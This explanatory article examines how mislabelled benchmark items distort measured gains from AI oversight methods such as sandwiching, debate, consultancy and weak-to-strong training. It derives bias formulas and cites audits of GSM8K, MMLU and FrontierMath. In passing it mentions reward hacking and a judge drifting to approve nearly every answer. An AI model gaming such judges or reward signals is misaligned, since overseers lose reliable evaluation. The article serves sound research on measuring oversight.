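# How errors in correctness labels bias the measured gains of AI oversight methods

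## What do oversight experiments measure, and against which answers?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is more capable than its supervisor. Developers steer current models largely through human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably check whether that code was safe or did what the user wanted.

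Researchers have proposed several oversight methods, including giving the human supervisor an AI assistant, having two models debate, and training a strong model to surpass the weaker teacher it learns from. They test a method on questions for which they already have answers. They measure how often judgments agree with those answers, both under the method and under a baseline, and the gain is the difference between the two accuracies. But some of the recorded answers are wrong. These errors can shrink the measured gain, inflate it or leave it unchanged, depending on which questions they affect and which people or models make the same mistakes.

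Oversight experiments test methods meant for uncheckable work on questions with known answers, so that the results can be measured. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, concede that where correct labels exist, one would simply train on them instead of using a weak judge. Their main experiments therefore withhold the labels from training and from the supervisor, and use them only to measure the results. This design is sensible, but it makes the measurements depend heavily on the labels being correct.

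### A question with two labels

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems. One asks how many apples Marin and a neighbour, Nancy, eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The correct answer is 2 × 4 × 30 = 240, but the dataset gives 150. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) flagged the item in a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, where 240 is not an option. They traced the mistake to the original worked solution, which in effect has Nancy eating one apple a day, giving (4 + 1) × 30 = 150.

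Here 240 is the *true label*, the answer that is actually right, and 150 is the *recorded label*, the answer that an experiment uses for scoring. An item on which the two differ is mislabelled, and the share of such items in a dataset is its label error rate, *e*. Every judge accordingly has two accuracies. The true accuracy, *a*, is the share of judgments that agree with the true labels. The measured accuracy, *m*, is the share that agree with the recorded ones, and it is normally the only one of the two that a paper can report. (A few questions have no single right answer. Land and Bikel cite a GSM8K problem about carriage hire whose wording supports both $75 and $105, and for an item like that the true label is partly a matter of convention.)

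Suppose, then, that an experimenter draws the apple question without knowing that its label is wrong.

### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues turned it into a working experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). In this design, the model's ability lies between that of non-experts, who understand the task but lack some skill or knowledge it requires, and that of experts, who have it. The non-experts use the oversight technique being tested to try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help. The experts judge the result only at the end.

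For the apple question, a participant who is weak at arithmetic might talk the problem through with an assistant that sometimes makes mistakes, catch one of the mistakes, and settle on 240. An expert working the problem by hand would confirm this answer.

The experiment that Bowman and colleagues ran, however, used no experts. In what they call a relaxation of the design, the existing answer key to a multiple-choice test stood in for the expert. This makes the experiment far cheaper, but the participant who answers 240 gets no credit because the key says 150, where a live expert might have noticed that the key was wrong.

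The score in this design is the share of final answers that match the key. Bowman and colleagues compared several conditions, or *arms*: unassisted people, the model alone with different prompting styles, and people working with the model. They used published estimates of expert accuracy as an upper reference point. The choice of baseline arm matters as much as the method. *Confirmation bias* (2025) compared structured assistance with plain consultation of the model, which is a harder baseline than an unaided person, and found no overall advantage.

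The 2022 experiment used recorded labels for more than scoring. Participants saw the recorded answer after each question, and the prompt for one of the model-only arms included five questions with their recorded answers. On each task, the researchers also excluded one of the five participants because that person's unassisted accuracy, measured against the recorded answers, was far higher than everyone else's. Bowman and colleagues expected participants to learn little from the feedback because the questions were so varied, and that seems right. Still, a wrong label could in principle mislead a participant as well as cause their answer to be scored incorrectly.

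### Debate and consultancy

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. The hope is that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one when a competent opponent is looking for flaws. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested a version with three rounds. In each round, both debaters write at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. After the last round, the judge reads the transcript and picks one of two answers.

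The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it before deciding. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens this to the ordinary case of a person deciding whether to accept one model's proposal. Khan and colleagues run every consultancy twice, once for each answer, and average the two accuracies, so the consultant argues for the answer recorded as wrong exactly half the time.

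That makes consultancy rather easy to beat, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They add an arm in which the judge answers without help, and another, open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would itself have given. In every arm, the score is the judge's accuracy against the dataset's labels.

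One of their tasks comes from GSM8K, the source of the apple question. A model writes 32 short programs for each problem. The experimenters run them all, then choose one whose output matches the dataset's answer as the "correct" option and one whose output differs as the "incorrect" option. The apple question can therefore enter the task only if some program prints the dataset's answer, 150. The "incorrect" option may well be a program that prints 240, which is the right answer. The debater for 240 then has the easier case, and if the judge follows the argument and chooses 240, the experiment counts an error. Worse, the "incorrect" option might be a program that prints 120 because it leaves out Nancy, and then neither option is right.

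Experimenters use the recorded label to help choose the pair of answer options, to identify which debater has the honest side, and to score the result. A wrong label does less harm in the second use than one might think, because both answers have a defender either way. Swapping the names "correct" and "incorrect" leaves the arguments much the same but changes which side gets the credit.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote their own pairs of statements, one true and one false, about a scientific or technological development. Human judges gave a verdict before and after reading the debate, so each judge's prior opinion served as the baseline. The researchers used correctness labels to score these verdicts and also to sort judges by whether their general belief about the topic was right to begin with. If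 a pair were mislabelled, a judge whom the debate had corrected would be counted as one whom it had misled.

In a second form of debate, the judge accepts or rejects one proposed solution. In 2026 work by Kenton and colleagues, a model solves a mathematics problem as "Alice" and criticises the solution as "Bob", and a weaker judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. An *answer checker*, a program or model that decides whether a final answer matches the reference answer, then supplies the official verdict. Suppose Alice correctly answers 240, Bob finds no errors, and the judge accepts the solution, but the reference answer is wrongly listed as 150. The checker marks Alice wrong, so the judge's correct decision is recorded as accepting a bad solution. The faulty label therefore introduces an error into both the solver's measured accuracy and the judge's.

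In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use a similar arrangement on programming problems and logic puzzles. Their critic is free to agree, and their baseline is open consultancy. They chose their two datasets after finding most alternatives either too easy for current models or noisily labelled. They score the judge by macro-F1, which weights the "correct" and "incorrect" classes equally, because plain accuracy would reward a judge that always gave the same verdict.

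### Weak-to-strong training and the performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues removed the human altogether and put a small model in the supervisor's place. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small model on recorded ground-truth labels. This is the weak supervisor. Have it label a fresh set of examples.
2. Train a large model on the weak supervisor's labels, mistakes included. This is the student.
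3. Train another copy of the large model on recorded ground-truth labels. This is the *ceiling model*, meant to show what the large model can do when the supervision is good.

The student could learn to copy its teacher, including the teacher's errors. If it does better than the teacher, it has used knowledge it already had.

Most tasks in these experiments are yes-or-no questions, so suppose the apple item reads "Is 240 the right answer?" and its recorded label is wrongly "no". The effect of that error depends on how the item is used. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with open models, divided its data into four parts. The first part uses recorded labels to train the supervisor, so the apple item would train it to reject a correct answer. The second and third parts use the supervisor's labels to train the student and to decide when training should stop, so the student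 isn't exposed to the recorded label. The fourth part uses recorded labels to test all the models, so any model that accepts 240 would lose a point. The ceiling model is trained directly on recorded labels, so it can learn any systematic errors they contain.

To summarise the outcome Burns and colleagues defined the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling model − weak supervisor)

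Each term is an accuracy on the test set. With clean labels, a weak supervisor at 0.70, a student at 0.80 and a ceiling model at 0.90 give

PGR = (0.80 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5.

The student has recovered half of the distance between its teacher and the ceiling. A PGR of 1 means that weak supervision worked as well as the recorded labels, and a PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its teacher. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR. The numerator is the student's gain over its teacher, and the denominator is also a difference between measured accuracies, so label errors can affect both.

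In 2026 Kenton and colleagues applied the metric outside its original setting, to debate. A model trained on a lone judge's verdicts set the bottom of the scale at 0.726, and one trained on reference answers set the top at 0.773. Debate scored 0.747, closing about 45% of the gap.

### Label error and sampling error

Any accuracy measured on a finite test is uncertain, because another draw of questions would have given a somewhat different figure. This is sampling error, and it shrinks as the test grows. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, write it out for a model that answers each of *n* questions *k* times. If μ is the model's average chance of a correct answer and σ² the variance of that chance from question to question, the variance of the score is

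(μ − μ² − σ²) / *nk* + σ² / *n*.

More answers per question reduce the first term only. More questions reduce both.

The effect can be large when the weak and ceiling models have similar accuracy. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a weak model at 11.4% and a ceiling model at 19.6% on 500 mathematics problems, a gap of 8.2 points. On a test of 5,000 problems, the gap was 10.8 points.

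Unlike sampling error, the bias from label errors does not shrink as the test grows. Suppose a judge's true accuracy is 0.80, but faulty labels lower its expected score to 0.77. With 400 items, the measured score will be about 0.77, with a standard error of 0.021. With 40,000 items from the same source, the standard error falls to 0.002, but the expected score is still 0.77. Asking the judge each question fifty times would not help either, since all fifty answers are scored against the same recorded label. An ordinary confidence interval does not reveal the bias, because it describes the scatter of scores around their expected value and is calculated as if the labels were correct.

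### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

A scorer with faulty labels can go wrong in two ways, and the apple question shows both. It denies credit for 240, which is right, and grants credit for 150, which is wrong. (It treats 120 properly: a wrong answer can still fail to match a wrong label.) Counting the two kinds of mistake separately takes a small table. Here is an invented case with 1,000 judgments:

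| | Scorer marks correct | Scorer marks incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Truly incorrect | 20 | 180 | 200 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly correct cases that the scorer marks correct, here 760 / 800 = 0.95. *Specificity* is the share of truly incorrect cases that it marks incorrect, here 180 / 200 = 0.90. The true accuracy is 0.80 and the measured accuracy is 0.78. They are close only because the 20 incorrect cases marked correct offset half of the 40 correct cases marked incorrect.

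*Youden's J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.85 for this scorer. The scorer credits a truly correct judgment with probability 0.95 and a truly incorrect one with probability 0.10, so each judgment that an oversight method turns from wrong to right adds 0.85 points to the expected score. With a perfect scorer, J is 1 and the same change adds a full point. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both arms, noisy scoring multiplies the expected difference between their scores by J. A scorer that tosses a coin has a J of 0, so every method gets the same expected score as its baseline.

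The same quantities describe a judge that accepts or rejects solutions. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tests a small model as a judge of GSM8K answers before and after another round of training that rewards answers the judge approves of. The judge's sensitivity stays at about 0.96, but its specificity falls from 0.35 to 0.09, which lowers J from 0.31 to 0.06. By the end, the judge accepts nearly every answer. The calculation counts an answer as "truly incorrect" if it differs from GSM8K's recorded answer, so a judge's measured specificity would fall if it correctly accepted 240 apples.

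## Where do wrong correctness labels come from, and how common are they?

To mark an answer right or wrong, an experiment needs a problem with a definite solution, a correct reference answer, and a way to compare submitted answers with the reference. Auditors have found faults in all three. If a label is meant to cover the reasoning as well as the final answer, it can also be wrong because bad reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer.

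### Wrong reference answers and broken problems

SVAMP, a collection of short arithmetic word problems, includes one about someone with 14 bags of cookies, each holding the same number, and 28 cookies and 86 candies in total. The problem is to find the number of bags of cookies. The correct answer is 14, which is given in the problem, but the recorded answer is 2, the number of cookies in each bag. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) corrected the label and kept the question when they revised samples from fifteen older benchmarks.

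They could not do the same for a GSM8K problem in which ten stalls hold 20 cows each and Mr Sylas shares 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The problem asks how many cows are in 8 of the stalls, and the answer is 8 × 22 = 176 if there are twenty stalls or 8 × 24 = 192 if there are ten. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, includes a high-school mathematics question that cannot be answered because it gives four options but omits the parametric equations for its curve. Vendrow and colleagues removed questions like these.

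Only the cookie question is mislabelled in the strict sense. The cow problem has no true label, so scoring it can only reward guessing what the writer had in mind. Audits often combine both kinds of fault in one error rate, so a dataset with a reported rate of 9% may contain very few reference answers that are strictly wrong.

In advanced subjects, faulty problems often leave out an assumption, and experts can disagree about whether it was obvious. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly strict rule in its audit of physics benchmarks. A problem counts as faulty only if the intended answer depends on the missing assumption and a reader cannot infer it unambiguously from the text.

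An error in a problem's wording can also produce a clear problem that differs from the one the writer intended. This happened in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The January 2026 changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public sample problem with a wording error. Several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written.

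### Answer checkers that misread correct answers

One problem in PHYBench, a set of physics problems, is to find the tension in a rope tied round three balls that support a fourth, each of weight *P*. The model GPT-5.6-Sol answered *P*/(3√6), and the reference answer is √6*P*/18. The two are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the reference answer. Ansari and colleagues report that the benchmark's own checker gave the model's answer no credit.

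That checker compares two expressions using fixed rules. When such rules find a match, the two answers are nearly always equal, but the rules miss many equivalent forms. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both tendencies in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are truly correct, was at least 0.99 for mathematics checkers. Recall (sensitivity) averaged 0.86 to 0.93, so the checkers rejected 7 to 14 of every 100 correct answers. On general science questions, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58.

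A checker that accepts almost no wrong answers has a specificity close to 1, so its Youden's J roughly equals its recall. If such a checker had a recall of 0.35 and the same error rates in both arms of an experiment, the measured difference between the arms would be about a third of the real one.

Checkers that use a language model to compare answers make a different mix of mistakes than rule-based checkers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while a model-based checker wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. The rule-based checker therefore lowered measured accuracy by 52/500, or 10.4 percentage points, and the model-based checker raised it by (168 − 81)/500, or 17.4 percentage points.

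These figures are shares of all 500 items, not rates among the correct or incorrect answers. Converting them into sensitivity and specificity requires knowing how many answers were truly correct. If 400 were, the rule-based checker's 52 false rejections would give it a sensitivity of 348/400 = 0.87, but if only 200 were, its sensitivity would be 148/200 = 0.74.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 226,000 responses that a checker had rejected and found that 38.5% of them, about 87,000, were correct. The share of rejections that are mistakes depends on the model as well as the checker. For example, if a checker has a sensitivity of 0.90 and perfect specificity, and a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, the checker rejects 8 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, so 29% of its rejections are mistakes. If a better model gets 90 right, the same checker rejects 9 correct answers and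 10 wrong ones, and the share rises to 47%.

Programming benchmarks tend to err in the other direction, marking wrong programs as correct. They test a submitted program by running it on a few inputs and comparing its output with the expected output. A buggy program passes if none of those inputs triggers the bug. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, added many more tests to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. Pass rates fell by as much as 19% to 29% because the new tests caught wrong programs that had passed the original ones.

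### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A checker that looks only at final answers can't detect when a right answer came from a faulty method. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets 1/4, which the checker marks correct, but the same method wrongly turns 12/24 into 1/4.

Whether this is a label error depends on the purpose of the label. In the 2026 debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct, so 1/4 should be labelled "correct" however she reached it. If Bob points out the illegitimate cancelling and the judge rejects the solution, the judge has made a mistake by the experiment's definition, even though Alice's reasoning is unsound. If the experiment instead asked judges to certify whole solutions, the judge would be right to reject this one, and the label "correct" would be an error.

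The format of the questions affects how often guessing or flawed reasoning produces a correct answer. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated symbolic expressions, so Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) treats lucky guesses as negligible. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's reviewers also check that shortcuts generally cannot replace real understanding. This makes a correct answer better evidence of good reasoning, but a flawed derivation can still produce the right answer.

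### Audits of older benchmarks

To find faulty questions cheaply, Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every one that at least one model got wrong. They called the cleaned datasets "platinum" benchmarks. In a sample of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the recorded answer of one more. That makes 27 faulty questions, or 9%. (Their introduction gives 5% for GSM8K, which is lower than their own counts.)

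The rates differed greatly between datasets. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in 2 of 270 high-school mathematics questions from MMLU and in 30 of 300 SVAMP questions. In TabFact, which asks whether a table supports a statement, they found faults in 30 of 200 examples. They removed 352 of 600 questions about photographs from VQA v2.0, including one that asked whether a baby had socks on, which the photograph didn't show. For reading comprehension, they report problems with up to 30% of examples, mostly because a question had more good answers than the dataset listed.

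All of these counts are lower bounds, because nobody reviewed the questions on which every model gave the recorded answer. Models can give that answer even when the question is faulty. In four of the datasets, including GSM8K, the share of faulty questions was larger than the share that leading models were reported to get wrong, so the models must have matched the recorded answer on some of the faulty questions.

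Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for suspicious patterns in the results of many models. Researchers who report a single average score for a model implicitly assume that one underlying ability accounts for most of its performance. If so, models that answer a valid question correctly should tend to have higher total scores. A question that stronger models tend to fail and weaker ones tend to pass doesn't fit this pattern, so an expert should check it. The audit by Land and Bikel that found the apple question uses a related technique.

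Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a sound question may break the rule because it tests some other skill, so the statistics can only suggest which questions to check. Across nine benchmarks, human experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. That figure is the search's best-case precision, not an error rate for any dataset.

Truong and colleagues tested their method on GSM8K against the labels from GSM8K-Platinum, the cleaned version of the dataset. Those labels mark 88 of 997 questions (8.8%) as invalid. This rate is close to the 9% from the sample of 300, but it is hardly independent confirmation, since the labels come from the same group's revision. None of the statistics Truong and colleagues tried found all 88 questions.

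An error rate of this size can change how good models rank. After the revision of GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second-highest among the models compared. When most models score around 95%, the few points that separate them can easily be smaller than the share of faulty questions.

### Physicists regrade the failures

Ansari and colleagues asked faculty members and graduate researchers to review questions in their own subfields from six physics benchmarks. The reviewers sorted each apparent failure into one of three groups: the model had made a mistake, the checker had rejected a correct answer, or the problem or its reference answer was defective. They reviewed 152 cases from the three benchmarks drawn from public sources and attributed only four to model mistakes.

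For these benchmarks and for HLE-Physics, the physics part of a difficult exam called Humanity's Last Exam, the reviewers checked only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. Errors are more common among such questions. The 97% of cases in which the model was not at fault is therefore a share of failures, and the share of faulty questions in the full datasets is much lower. The audit also could find correct answers marked wrong but not wrong answers marked correct, so the corrected scores are probably slightly too high.

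The rise on PHYBench was mostly due to the checker. GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy over four attempts rose from 26.5% to 90.2%, while the number of questions fell from 100 to 87. Even if the model had failed all 13 dropped questions, removing them would have raised its score only to about 30%. Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6-Sol by 20 points under the original scoring, but after correction the two were within half a point of each other. The original checker seems to have handled Gemini's way of writing answers better than GPT-5.6-Sol's.

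The evidence from HLE-Physics is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the 116 that Ansari and colleagues retained. If the model had failed all 86 dropped questions, removing them would by itself have raised its score to 82%. So the rise doesn't necessarily mean that many of the model's correct answers had been marked wrong. What it shows depends heavily on whether the reviewers were right to discard those questions.

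CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, gives a cleaner result. The reviewers repaired 29 problems, discarded one and left 20 unchanged, so 60% needed repair or removal. The same model-based checker graded the answers before and after the review, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, so better problem statements and reference answers must account for nearly all of the increase. However, the 60% includes problems that only needed a convention spelled out, and some of their original reference answers may have been correct.

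Grading can greatly affect a model's score on CritPt, a set of research-level physics challenges. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks, had reported 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues did not have the official reference answers, so their physicists derived new ones for 56 of the challenges. Before any changes to the problem statements, the model scored 82.6% on those 56. If it had failed all the other 14, it would still have scored 66% on the full set, about twice the reported figure. The choice of challenges therefore cannot explain the gap, most of which must come from differences in reference answers, checking or how the model was run.

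### FrontierMath: from 7% to 42%

Specialists write and review FrontierMath's problems, and a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve. Even so, label errors were more common than early checks had suggested. When Epoch AI arranged second reviews of a random subsample, about 1 problem in 20 needed a correction. Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems in the original release were faulty, counting fatal ambiguities as well as errors in the answer key or the checking program. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems.

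FrontierMath has a main part, Tiers 1–3, and a harder part, Tier 4. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. The rate was slightly lower in Tier 4 (38%) than in Tiers 1–3 (43%).

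Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. A small error in this kind of problem is hard to catch without solving the problem again, which is probably why human reviewers missed so many.

The low early estimate also affected a conclusion about what models could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that models had together solved 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1–3 at least once. It guessed that repeated runs would raise this to 70% at most, allowed 10% for faulty problems, and concluded that the remaining 20% were likely out of reach for the models of the time. But it later corrected or removed 43% of the problems in those tiers. If the unsolved problems were mostly the faulty ones, the models had already solved nearly every sound problem at least once.

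Epoch AI says that scores rose across the board on the corrected version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The clearest before-and-after comparison from its own evaluations is for GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model originally solved 6 of the 48 private problems, or 13%. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that a grading fault had left several models, including GPT-5 Pro, without credit for one problem. Adding that problem would bring GPT-5 Pro to 7 of 48, or 15%. On the corrected version it scored 19.5%, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which takes the figure from Epoch AI's data file. That corresponds to 8 of 41 problems. About half of the increase since January comes from the smaller number of problems, since 7 of 41 would be 17%, and the other half comes from one more solved problem.

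GPT-5.5, a stronger model, gained much more. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives its Tier 4 score before the correction as 35.4%, or 17 of 48. Afterwards it scored about 75%, according to Epoch AI results reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The correction cannot explain the whole gain, because even if GPT-5.5 had kept its 17 solutions and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored 29 of 41, or 71%. The last few points must come from random variation or different test settings.

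Even with that allowance, GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5 Pro grew from about 20 points on the faulty version to about 55 on the corrected one, because the better model could not show its advantage on broken problems.

The top models already had similar scores on the old version. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. When the corrected version appeared, the newer Claude Fable 5 led with 87% and 88%. We can't tell from these scores how much of the jump is due to progress and how much to better labels, because they come from different models.

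### Error rates in the datasets used for oversight

Oversight experiments mostly use datasets that are older and easier than FrontierMath. Bowman and colleagues used questions from MMLU and QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, and Khan and colleagues also used QuALITY. The best estimate for MMLU comes from Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), who had experts recheck questions from all 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* estimates that 6.5% of the questions contain an error. The rate varies widely by subject. More than half of the virology questions they analysed had an error, while Vendrow and colleagues found errors in 2 of 270 high-school mathematics questions. An experiment that uses only a few MMLU subjects could therefore have a label error rate far from the average.

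The figures for QuALITY and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, are indirect evidence of label errors. They measure how often capable people disagreed with the recorded answer, and some of those people were wrong. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2022) reports human accuracy of 93.5%. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts answering questions in their own field agreed with the recorded answer 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect. The remaining 26% must include many questions that were too hard for the experts who tried them, so the true error rate is presumably well below 26%.

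For code, Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. The figure for MATH covers only the checker's errors, and any wrong reference answers would add to it.

| Dataset | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.5% | Questions with any error, from expert rechecking (Gema and colleagues) |
| GSM8K | 9% | Badly written or mislabelled questions in a sample of 300, a lower bound (Vendrow and colleagues) |
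| HumanEval (code tests) | 11% | Defective reference solutions; tests that accept wrong programs are extra (Liu and colleagues) |
| MATH | 10.4% | Correct answers that one rule-based checker rejected, as a share of the 500 items in MATH-500 |
| QuALITY | 6.5%, indirect | Human disagreement with the recorded answer (Pang and colleagues) |
| GPQA | 26% to 35%, indirect | Expert disagreement with the recorded answer (Rein and colleagues) |

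## How do wrong labels change a measured accuracy and a measured gain?

If 10% of a test's labels are wrong, a judge's score falls by 10 points only if the judge answers every mislabelled item correctly. The judge gains credit for choosing an answer wrongly recorded as correct, and choosing any other wrong answer doesn't change the score.

### The bias identity

Divide a test into its correctly labelled items, which make up a share 1 − *e*, and its mislabelled items, which make up the share *e*. Let *C* be the share of correctly labelled items that an arm gets right. For the mislabelled items, let *R* be the share that the arm truly gets right and *M* the share on which its answer matches the wrong label. Then

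*a* = (1 − *e*)*C* + *eR*

*m* = (1 − *e*)*C* + *eM*

The correctly labelled items contribute the same amount to both accuracies, so subtracting one line from the other leaves

*m* = *a* − *e*(*R* − *M*).

On the apple question, an answer of 240 counts towards *R*, 150 towards *M*, and 120 towards neither. If there are only two options, every incorrect judgment matches the wrong label, so *M* = 1 − *R* and the identity becomes *m* = *a* − *e*(2*R* − 1).

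Suppose a judge has a true accuracy of 0.80 on 1,000 items, 100 of which are mislabelled. If the judge truly gets 60 of those 100 right and matches the wrong label on 30, its measured accuracy is 0.80 − 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.77. If it instead gets 30 right and matches the wrong label on 60, its measured accuracy is 0.83.

The identity follows from counting answers, so it holds exactly for any test and any pattern of errors. It also covers multiple-choice items that omit the right answer, like the version of the apple question without 240. Nobody can answer such an item correctly, so the item adds nothing to *R* and can only raise measured accuracy relative to true accuracy.

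For a gain, write the identity once for the method (arm 1) and once for the baseline (arm 0), and subtract:

*m*₁ − *m*₀ = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) − *e*[(*R*₁ − *R*₀) − (*M*₁ − *M*₀)].

The last term is the bias. It is zero if the two arms are equally accurate on the mislabelled items and match the wrong labels equally often. The measured gain is then exact, however many labels are wrong, even though both measured accuracies may be wrong.

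### Independent noise shrinks the gain

Under independent noise, the label errors have nothing to do with which items an arm gets right. On average, then, the arm does as well on the mislabelled items as on the rest, and *R* = *a*. It gives a wrong answer on the remaining 1 − *a*. If there are *k* options and the wrong labels fall evenly on the *k* − 1 wrong ones, one in every *k* − 1 of those wrong answers matches the label, so *M* = (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1). Putting both into the identity gives

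*m* = *a*[1 − *ek*/(*k* − 1)] + *e*/(*k* − 1).

The last term is the same for both arms and cancels when one measured accuracy is subtracted from the other:

measured gain = true gain × [1 − *ek*/(*k* − 1)].

The factor is 1 − 2*e* for two options and 1 − 4*e*/3 for four. For free answers, where *k* is in effect very large, it is 1 − *e*. This factor is Youden's J, which is the probability that the scorer credits a right answer, 1 − *e*, minus the probability that it credits a wrong one, *e*/(*k* − 1).

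With a label error rate of 0.10 and a method that raises true accuracy from 0.70 to 0.90, the results are as follows.

| Answer format | Factor | Measured baseline | Measured method | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.80 | 0.660 | 0.820 | 0.160 |
| Four options | 0.867 | 0.640 | 0.813 | 0.173 |
| Free answers | 0.90 | 0.630 | 0.810 | 0.180 |

Free-form answers give the lowest scores but the most accurate measured gain. In either format, wrong labels cause some correct answers to be marked wrong, and the oversight method loses more points this way because it gives more correct answers. With two options, wrong judgments on mislabelled items are also marked correct. The baseline makes more wrong judgments, so it gains more undeserved points and the measured gain shrinks further.

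Wrong labels distort claims about relative improvement more than claims about absolute improvement. In this example, the true error rate falls from 0.30 to 0.10, a cut of two thirds. With two options, the measured error rate falls from 0.34 to 0.18, a cut of less than half.

The assumption that wrong labels fall evenly on the wrong options is often doubtful. The label 150 on the apple question came from a natural misreading, and a judge who makes the same mistake will match it. If the same share *q* of each arm's wrong answers on mislabelled items match the label, and the noise is otherwise independent, the factor becomes 1 − *e*(1 + *q*), which lies between 1 − 2*e* and 1 − *e* for any number of options.

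*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) derives the same straight-line relation and demonstrates it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The researchers gave wrong labels to 36% of the images and trained a neural network on them. With ten classes, the factor is 1 − 0.36 × 10/9 = 0.60. They plotted the network's measured accuracy against its true accuracy after each pass through the data, and the points lay almost exactly on the predicted line.

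If measured accuracy rises in a straight line with true accuracy, wrong labels don't change the order in which methods rank. Toner and Storkey prove that the model with the highest measured accuracy is guaranteed to be the best, whatever the models and the data, if and only if the label noise affects every item at the same rate, spreads evenly over the wrong classes, and leaves the true class the most likely label. In one of their examples, 42% of labels were wrong and each class tended to be confused with one particular other class. The decision tree with the highest measured accuracy had a true accuracy 18% lower than the best tree's. But a neural network trained on the same data reached its highest measured and true accuracies at nearly the same point, so a ranking can still be right when it isn't guaranteed to be. The 42% error rate is also far above the rates that auditors have found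 in most of the datasets used for oversight.

### The same result in epidemiology

Epidemiologists studied this shrinkage long before anyone tested oversight methods, because they compare disease rates between groups using diagnoses that are sometimes wrong. In 1954 Irwin Bross asked how such mistakes affect the usual significance tests. He noted that doctors both miss some cases and mistake other conditions for the disease. Evans, Guttman and colleagues, in *Bayesian Analysis of Binary Data Subject to Misclassification*, credit him with showing that the observed proportions are in general biased.

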